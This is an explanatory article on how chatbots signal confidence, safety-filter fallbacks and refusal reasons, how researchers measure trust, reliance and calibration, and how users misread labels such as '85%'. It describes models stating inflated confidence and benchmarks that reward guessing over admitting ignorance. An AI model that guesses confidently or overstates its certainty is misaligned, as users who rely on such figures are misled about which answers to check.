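# How chatbots show uncertainty, safety status and reasons for refusing, and what this does to trust

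## What can a chatbot tell its user besides the answer, and how is trust measured?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Most current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible writing. A wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so many chat products also show indicators. An indicator is anything an interface shows about an answer or the system besides the answer itself, such as a percentage or a warning label. Most indicators concern the system's confidence in its answer, whether a safeguard has acted, or why the system declines a request.

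Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the bridge in her town opened. It answers 1931 and adds that it is sure of the decade but less sure of the year. That addition is a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt. The interface could instead show "70%" beside the date. Both express confidence, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If about seven in ten answers marked 70% are right, the system is well calibrated.

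Suppose another user asks which pool chemicals react dangerously with each other. A grey line above the reply reads, "A safety filter stopped the first response. A different model wrote this one." The filter is a safeguard, a mechanism that blocks, changes or redirects a response to prevent harm. The grey line is a safety notice, and handing the request to another model, usually a less capable one, is a fallback. The notice isn't about whether the reply is true, but a user who knows a weaker model wrote it has some reason to check it.

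Suppose a man asks a chatbot how many sleeping pills would quiet his neighbour's dog. The chatbot refuses to give a dose, explains that the dog could die, and describes what owners and vets can do about barking. This reply combines a refusal and its reason with partial compliance, which means giving general information without the detail that could do harm. Chatbots also decline to answer questions because they don't know the answer.

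The woman who asked about the bridge has to decide whether to write 1931 in her essay. The man who asked about the dog was refused a dose, so he has to decide whether to take the refusal as final, reword his request or look elsewhere. Researchers can't apply the standard measures of reliance to his decision, because those measures need an answer that somebody can accept or reject.

### Trust and reliance

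Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, use the most common definition of trust, which John Lee and Katrina See wrote for automation in 2004. In this definition, trust is the attitude of a person who expects a system to help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they mostly use questionnaires. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants finished a task with a chatbot and then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with statements such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", as well as statements about deception and suspicion.

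The questionnaire that AI researchers use most often, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has seven favourable statements and five unfavourable ones. Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. The single scale fitted the ratings poorly, and only a version with separate scores for trust and distrust reached acceptable quality. A user may therefore find a chatbot dependable and still be wary of it, but averaging all twelve statements would give that user a middling score that hides both opinions.

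Reliance is what a person does with the answer, for example adopting it or checking it. Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. (A bystander, who only watches the system or lives with its effects, may trust or distrust it without relying on it in this sense at all.)

Researchers usually express overreliance and underreliance as fractions, but they use different denominators, so overreliance percentages from different papers are often not comparable. *From Text to Trust* (2025) takes all the tasks on which the AI model was wrong and counts how often the participant made the same decision as the model. This includes mistakes that users would have made without the AI's advice because they already believed the wrong answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and only cases where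 the two differed count. Overreliance is then the share of wrong recommendations to which people switched. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), ten looked mainly at final decisions, ten also took account of what people had thought before the advice, and two followed a third scheme.

### Why a questionnaire score and behaviour can move apart

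People who trust a system more tend to follow its advice more, but the link is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is about 18%.

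Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people may say they are unlikely to follow an assistant's advice and still adopt its answer. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each. At the end, these students rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them had adopted its answer to the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had picked a fifth question on which the student felt very unsure.

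This is understandable, because the students gave their rating after the fifth question, when they had seen one more result, and a person with no idea of the answer loses little by following a bad adviser. But it means that people who report little trust in an assistant can still follow its bad advice when they need help. When people weren't shown the correct answers, they did not come to prefer the better assistant. A consistently wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

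Convenience can also lead people to use a source they trust less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought human experts were more trustworthy than AI but used AI more. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but valued being able to "check it privately without anyone judging me". These findings come from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so they suggest a reason but don't show how common it is.

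Trust can also rise while the answers stay the same. In the essay *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people take fluent, friendly language for competence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found some evidence of a related effect on behaviour in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". People agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong. The analysis held trust scores constant, so a difference in those scores doesn't explain the result. The evidence is not overwhelming (p = .03, and the effect was not significant across right and wrong answers combined), but a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

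### A worked example: 100 answers

Even a perfect record of a user's behaviour needs careful interpretation. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user who accepts everything ends with 80 correct answers. The developer then adds an indicator, and the same user becomes more selective. She accepts 70 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 22, looks for the correct answers herself, and finds half of them, so she ends with 81 correct answers.

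| | Accepts everything | With the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Truth found alone after rejecting | none needed | 11 of 22 |
| Correct in the end | 80 | 81 |

Overreliance has dropped from 100% to 40%, but accuracy has risen by only one answer. She avoided 12 wrong answers, but she also rejected 10 right ones and had to do 22 searches, half of which failed. If she had found the truth in only 10 of the 22 cases, she would have ended up with 80 right answers, the same as without the indicator. If she had found it every time, she would have had 92. So the benefit of the indicator depends at least as much on her own ability to find answers as on the indicator itself.

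It is easy to overestimate users' ability to check a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more ordinary web pages were not measurably more accurate, while those who consulted another AI source were. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which search results mislead, so this is a hard case, but it shows that people can check an answer without finding out whether it is right.

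Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, use a calculation to show that, in general, you can learn very little about how accurate people's decisions are from how often they follow an AI. If the AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, they get everything right when they override it only where it is wrong, but score 33.3% when they override it only where it is right. This assumes two options per question, so that rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, which is not the case for the user in the table.

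Final accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same while behaviour changes a great deal. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 report it. It also treats all failures as equal. Of the 19 questions the user in the table fails to answer correctly, 8 are ones where she accepted a falsehood from the chatbot and 11 are ones where her own search failed. If she knows that a search failed, she can at least leave the question open. The difference between these failures hardly matters for a date in an essay, but for the dose of a medicine it could matter more than anything else in the table.

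The remedy is to report accuracy, overreliance and underreliance side by side. *From Text to Trust* reported all three when it tested whether analyses written by a language model help people who get AI advice on predicting incomes and criminal reoffending. None of the three changed significantly. A reader who saw only the accuracy result couldn't have told this outcome from a tradeoff like the one in the table.

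### How much people check already

To tell whether an indicator makes people check more, researchers need to know how much people check in ordinary use. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found that 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, while only 36.6% agreed that they generally trust the answers. Pyae found no sign that people who trusted chatbots less checked more. The correlation between trust and checking was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17, which makes a strong link unlikely but leaves room for a weak one. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given the same rating to every item, the correlation was −.12, still not distinguishable from zero.

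Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model classify users' replies to 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of those, the user either checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it by disputing the answer or offering a correction. In the rest, the user carried on. The rate varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, the top tenth had rates above 70%.

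These chats already contain some indicators, such as hedges and refusals. Relative to acceptance, replies that checked the answer were slightly more common after an expression of uncertainty (a ratio of 1.10). The 28.7% figure is therefore a baseline for chat products as people used them up to October 2025, not for answers without indicators.

The two headline figures differ less than they appear to, because Pyae counted people and Biswas and Lin counted replies. A person who questions one answer in three can truthfully agree that they double-check.

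Still, self-reports have obvious weaknesses. "Double-check" can mean reading a paragraph again or spending an hour in a library, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful. Pyae measured trust and checking with one statement each, in a sample made up largely of young people in computing and engineering. Yazan and colleagues recorded visits to web pages with a browser extension and got a different result. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so those who checked may have trusted chatbots less because they had the chance to find errors. Every question page also had a search button, so these numbers can't serve as a baseline for everyday checking.

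Chat logs leave out whatever happens outside the chat. A user who checks a textbook and then carries on counts as accepting the answer, and one who leaves without replying doesn't appear in Biswas and Lin's data at all. This is probably a large omission. For *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, interviewed 129 users, and 51% described checking its output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests or another person. They were volunteers from courses on using AI well, so the share among ordinary users may be much lower. The same gap makes it hard to interpret a finding in Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), an analysis of 9,830 conversations. Users' rate of checking facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced things like documents or code. Perhaps polished work made users less careful,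 or perhaps they were running the code somewhere else.

A Reuters Institute survey suggests that people rarely check chatbots' news answers against outside sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Because the respondents include people who never get news from chatbots, the 4% understates the share of actual users who click through.

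Researchers can't calculate overreliance from Pyae's survey or the logs that Biswas and Lin used, because neither records which answers were right. A user who accepts four answers in five may be careless, or may be correctly rejecting the one answer in five that is wrong. To tell which, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, and that usually means an experiment in which participants work on questions they didn't choose.

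## Where does a chatbot's confidence figure come from, and how accurate is it?

Researchers can also use questions with known answers to test whether a "70%" beside an answer is accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods for producing such a figure into three groups. A developer can use the probabilities that the model gives its own words, ask the model how sure it is, or have it answer several times and check whether the answers agree.

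### The probabilities of the words

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, and then it picks one. Software normally stores these probabilities as natural logarithms, so 0 means certainty and larger negative numbers mean less likely pieces. Villavicencio and colleagues needed a score for each word in an experiment on confidence displays at three levels of detail, and they used this formula:

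uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean log probability)

Suppose a word consists of three pieces with log probabilities of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.60. The mean is −0.25, and exp(−0.25) is 0.78, so the word's uncertainty is 0.22.

Averaging keeps a long word from looking doubtful just because it has many pieces. Multiplying the three probabilities would instead give the probability of the whole word, which is only 0.47. But averaging also hides the third piece's uncertainty of 0.45, which is the figure the user needs if that piece holds the last digits of a year.

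This method takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But a developer who rents a model from another company gets only the probabilities that the company passes on. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested the five most likely candidates for each piece of text, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned only one.

The bigger problem is that the probability measures how well a piece of text fits what comes before it, not whether the claim is true. Once a model has written "Isambard Kingdom", the next word will almost certainly be "Brunel", even if the sentence credits him with a bridge that opened 72 years after his death. A popular myth can also get high probabilities, because so many people have written it down.

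A chatbot's confidence figure can also be too low. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing. The model has to divide its probability among them, so each wording can have a low probability even when the model strongly favours Paris.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the whole answer is a single letter, and a model's probabilities on them can be very good. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on such questions after its initial training on text. The later training that turned it into a chatbot made its calibration worse. GPT-4 is an old model, but its results show that a model can lose good calibration before it is released.

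### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to tell the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. This works with any chatbot and takes only a few extra words.

A chatbot generates its confidence figure as text, in the same way as it generates the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people talk when they are sure, but not how reliable such talk is. That is a good reason to distrust the figure until somebody has tested it, but it doesn't show that the figure is worthless, since the answers are also generated text and many of them are right.

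The number may also depend on how the developer asks for it, which ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge as a limitation of *ConfidenceBench*, their test of self-stated confidence. Some of the test's four-option questions have answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The better models tended to state 25% on these questions, although they guessed right considerably more often. So "25%" seems to be partly a conventional way of writing "I don't know".

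### Comparing several answers

The developer can also put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and group the answers by meaning. If the model has no real basis for an answer, it will often give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this disagreement as follows, where p is the share of the answers that have a given meaning:

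semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all meanings)

If six of ten answers date the bridge to 1931, three to 1932 and one to 1929, the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. A developer who wants to display a percentage could show the share of answers that give the most common year, here 60%, but would still have to test how well calibrated that figure is.

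This method solves the Paris problem, because all three wordings count as one answer. But it takes far more computing than the other two, since ten answers take about ten times as much as one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead estimates the disagreement from the model's internal calculations while it writes a single answer. This takes much less computing but is less accurate, and it requires access to those calculations. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still uses repeated answers, but with a statistical method that greatly reduces the computing needed.

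Comparing repeated answers can only reveal errors that vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten identical right answers. Pawar and colleagues found that this is common. In their tests on seven sets of questions, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions.

The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, which Pawar and colleagues grouped by a numerical measure of similarity. Two summaries that differ in a single number can easily end up in the same group. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of strict groups did much better on these summaries, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. (AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)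 The repeated answers therefore probably did differ, but the grouping was too coarse to separate them.

Across all seven sets, ordinary semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4. A score based on word probabilities, taken over the same repeated answers, reached 0.56 to 0.81. But among wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, 21% to 56%, depending on the set, had word probabilities that indicated less uncertainty than those of the typical right answer. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. One family of classifiers gave the best result in nearly half of their comparisons, but no method was best everywhere. Neither signal will detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time with high word probabilities.

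### How to measure calibration

To test a confidence figure, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's figure with the share that is right. Suppose a chatbot marks 60 answers 90% and another 40 answers 60%. Of the first group, 45 are right, which is 75%, so the chatbot is overconfident by 15 points. Of the second, 24 are right, which is exactly 60%. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

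0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

The chatbot's figures are therefore off by 9 percentage points on average.

Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. In this example, 69 of the 100 answers are right. If the chatbot had marked every answer 69%, its calibration error would have been zero, but the figures wouldn't have shown the user which answers to check. To do that, they need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures. In the example, AUROC is only 0.58, because 15 of the 31 wrong answers carry the higher mark.

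A low calibration error does not mean that a model's answers are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The error also depends on how researchers group the answers, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. This is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues rely mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.1875.

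### How accurate are current models?

Researchers published several measurements of self-stated confidence in 2026, on very different tasks. ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including physical puzzles, exact arithmetic and recall of particular words from well-known books. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, giving them either only the relevant documents or the same documents mixed in with many more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts about unsolved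 mathematics problems.

| Task | Expected calibration error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-5 0.07, Claude Opus 4.6 0.07, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.09, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.34 | ffrench-Constant and colleagues |
| Gaps in proofs | GPT-5.2 0.12, Gemini 3.1 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 0.13 | *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* |
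| Financial questions, relevant documents only | Claude Fable 5 0.05, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.16 | calculated from the figures of Sánchez |
| Financial questions, buried documents | Claude Fable 5 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.19 | calculated from the figures of Sánchez |
| Logic problems, before solving | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.34, GPT-5.4 0.48 | *Beyond Calibration* |
| Unsolved conjectures, before trying | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 0.51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

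The best models do well on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, though one person is a weak baseline. Recent models are not always well calibrated, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, and almost all its confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%.

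The researchers used different questions and groupings and asked at different moments, so the table isn't a ranking of models. Still, the errors seem to depend on the task at least as much as on the model.

Sánchez also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on an easy quiz about reading charts, which allows a cleaner comparison. On the quiz, its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and 97.1% of its answers were right, which looks like excellent calibration. On the financial questions, when it was given only the relevant documents, its stated confidence averaged 98.5% but 82.9% of its answers were right. Its confidence didn't fall when the questions got harder, so the close match on the quiz reflects how easy the quiz was more than the model's ability to judge its own accuracy. All 123 of its answers to the financial questions carried a figure of 90% or more, which gives a user almost no help in choosing which ones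 to check.

Claude Fable 5 varied its figures more. With only the relevant documents in the folder, it was right 94.8% of the time when it stated 90% or more (94.5% on average), but only 65% of the time when it stated between 80% and 89%. That lower group had just 20 answers, but the result was the same for 26 answers in the buried condition. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong over details such as date formats, so both models are probably somewhat less overconfident than they appear here.

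Errors among confident answers matter most to a user who checks only the doubtful ones. On the proof tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the same overall calibration error, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12. The other models in that test had worse overall calibration than the three in the table.

*Beyond Calibration* found that a model's confidence is often more accurate after it has worked through the problem, but not always. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Confidence in recalled facts was more accurate and changed less.

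The worst figure in the table comes from the hardest task. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model settled nine of these, which is impressive, but its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

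Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because a model that picks the problems it considers most solvable will pick many that it has overrated. A forecast about research also differs from confidence in a finished answer, so the gap doesn't show that a chatbot's "60%" on an everyday question means 10%.

These forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated ones, as long as she ignores the percentages themselves. The same may be true of everyday answers. If a chatbot's confidence figures are too high but still tend to be higher for right answers, a user can use them to decide which answers to check first, but she can't safely use them to decide which checks to skip.

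### When should a model say that it doesn't know?

Some gaps in a model's knowledge are predictable. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model will make mistakes about arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. It can avoid stating a false birthday by declining to answer.

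Whether it should decline depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state this openly. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The text of the 2025 paper says 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and so does the version that *Nature* published in 2026.)

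If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is exactly 75% likely to be right gains nothing on average by answering, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. It gains 0.6 points on average at 90% and loses 0.6 at 60%, so it should answer above the 75% threshold and decline below it. The threshold should be higher where a mistake could hurt someone. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

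Ordinary tests have a threshold of zero. A wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so even a wild guess is worth making. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it names a random date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but it gets nothing for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some, but possibly less than for an answer that contains false claims. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage over one that admits what it doesn't know.

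The *Nature* paper shows how large this advantage can be. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but if 3 points were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score higher, at −0.46 points per question against −2.10. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining questions rather than knowing less.

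Telling a model about the penalty doesn't make it decline often enough. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often when the stated threshold was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

A low-compute version of the third estimation method reduces wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no stated penalty for wrong answers, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. It also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%. Most users would probably accept that trade for medical questions, but the safer system would score ten points lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

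A threshold's usefulness also depends on how accurate the confidence figure is. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered every question if it had followed its own figures, even at a threshold of 90%. Because 17.1% of its answers were wrong, it would have lost an average of 0.71 points per question.

Better tests wouldn't remove every incentive to guess, since users in one experiment were less satisfied with "I am unable to answer" than with false answers (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*). But a chatbot can also give a less precise answer that is still useful, as the one that was sure of the bridge's decade but not the year did. The scoring rule doesn't cover such answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that its categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are deliberately simple.

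## How do people read "I'm not sure", "85%" and "high confidence"?

Even an accurate confidence figure can mislead people who misread it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States. The first and last authors are at the University of Copenhagen. The other four worked at Meta during the research, and Meta has its own chatbot, so it has an interest in the results.

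### What "85%" can mean

The eight interviewees looked at mock-ups of a phone chat about a medicine's side effects, with the chatbot's confidence displayed in several ways. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer is right. Others took it as the share of the answer that is right, or the share that comes from the cited source. One woman assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer. "So I wouldn't need to do that," she said. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

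Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the side effects of his new tablets. The chatbot lists 20, links to a leaflet and shows "85%" underneath.

| What he takes 85% to mean | What he concludes | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the list is wrong | Checks the list if a mistake could harm him |
| The share of the answer that is right | 17 of the side effects are real and three are not | Tries to find the three false ones |
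| The share taken from the source | 17 of the side effects come from the leaflet | Opens the leaflet to find the other three, and trusts the 17 |
| Proof of checking | The chatbot has verified the list | Stops there |

If the figure is well calibrated, 85 of 100 such lists are right. The man who looks for three false side effects will usually be looking for mistakes that don't exist. The man who thinks the chatbot has done the checking is worse off, because he won't look for errors in the 15 lists that are wrong. Calibration concerns only the first meaning, so improving it does little for people who read the figure in one of the other ways. Even the first meaning is unclear for a long answer, because someone has to decide whether a list that leaves out one side effect counts as right.

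Eight people aged 16 to 29 can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. The interpretations may be the paper's most important finding, but neither the survey nor the experiment asked what people thought a percentage meant.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is also vague if nobody explains how the chatbot arrived at it. They have a point, since readers can see an exact figure without knowing what it measures.

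### How much an indicator changes belief

In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and entertainment. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common of the seven ways of checking listed in the survey. Perhaps people don't think to ask, or doubt that the reply would be useful.

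Warren and colleagues showed each participant one screenshot of a chat in which a user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, doctors recommend. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

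Some participants saw no indicator. The others saw one of the following:

- a text label for high or low confidence under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence figure of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, plus a sentence in the answer such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a warning that few sources give the same instructions.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The table gives the effects on trust as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

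| What varied | Before people knew whether the answer was right | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Type of indicator | 0.3% | no significant effect |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.2% | 48.5% |
| Topic | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The 0.3% is easy to misread because it compares types of indicator, and each type with a confidence level includes both high and low versions, whose effects partly cancel out. Comparing high with low confidence is a better test of whether people respond to the confidence level shown. People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. This difference is small, but in the same group, right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected people's belief about as much as the truth of the answer did.

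This is stronger evidence that wrong answers are hard to spot than that labels sway people. On average, people still rated wrong answers between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". Warren and colleagues found no sign that the confidence level mattered less when the answer was wrong, so labelling a wrong answer "high confidence" probably makes it slightly more believable.

Percentages received the lowest trust ratings. Text labels scored 0.13 standard deviations higher and source icons 0.16 higher, but none of the indicators differed significantly from having no indicator. Text labels may have scored higher than percentages because people read "high confidence" as more than 85% and "low confidence" as more than 30%, but the experiment didn't test this. Lower trust may be appropriate, since half the answers were wrong.

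People were more sceptical of the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw. Before they knew whether the answer was right, their trust was 0.25 standard deviations lower than for gardening and 0.15 lower than for the physics calculation. Some of this scepticism remained after they found out. They may reasonably have demanded more from an answer about a drug dose. The advice to consult a healthcare professional may also have lowered their trust, since it ended both medical answers but was absent from the basic gardening and physics answers. The medical results come from one question about one drug, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine in general.

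Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions. Their statistical tests don't clearly support this, because the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

The experiment may well understate the effect of indicators in real use. Participants saw one static picture and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study a line of small text.

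### Confidence that people infer from the text

Many chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge them by the writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. In the study, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers, most of them with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants didn't see the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from word probabilities.

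When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. On both kinds of question, their estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' confidence. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' word probabilities contained useful information that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

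The overestimation partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the two models that took the multiple-choice test got only 55% and 50% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high. Guessing too high can't explain the poor AUROC, however, since doing so on every question doesn't lower it.

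In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. People believed the answers much more when the models sounded surer. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is no real difference.

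So a developer who adds an explanation to help users judge an answer may only make them believe it more. The models in this experiment are old, and current ones may hedge differently, but the effect of length comes from how people read, which has probably changed less.

Hedging can also introduce new mistakes. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 chose the right answer, that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Telling a model to express doubt can evidently lead it to invent reasons for doubt.

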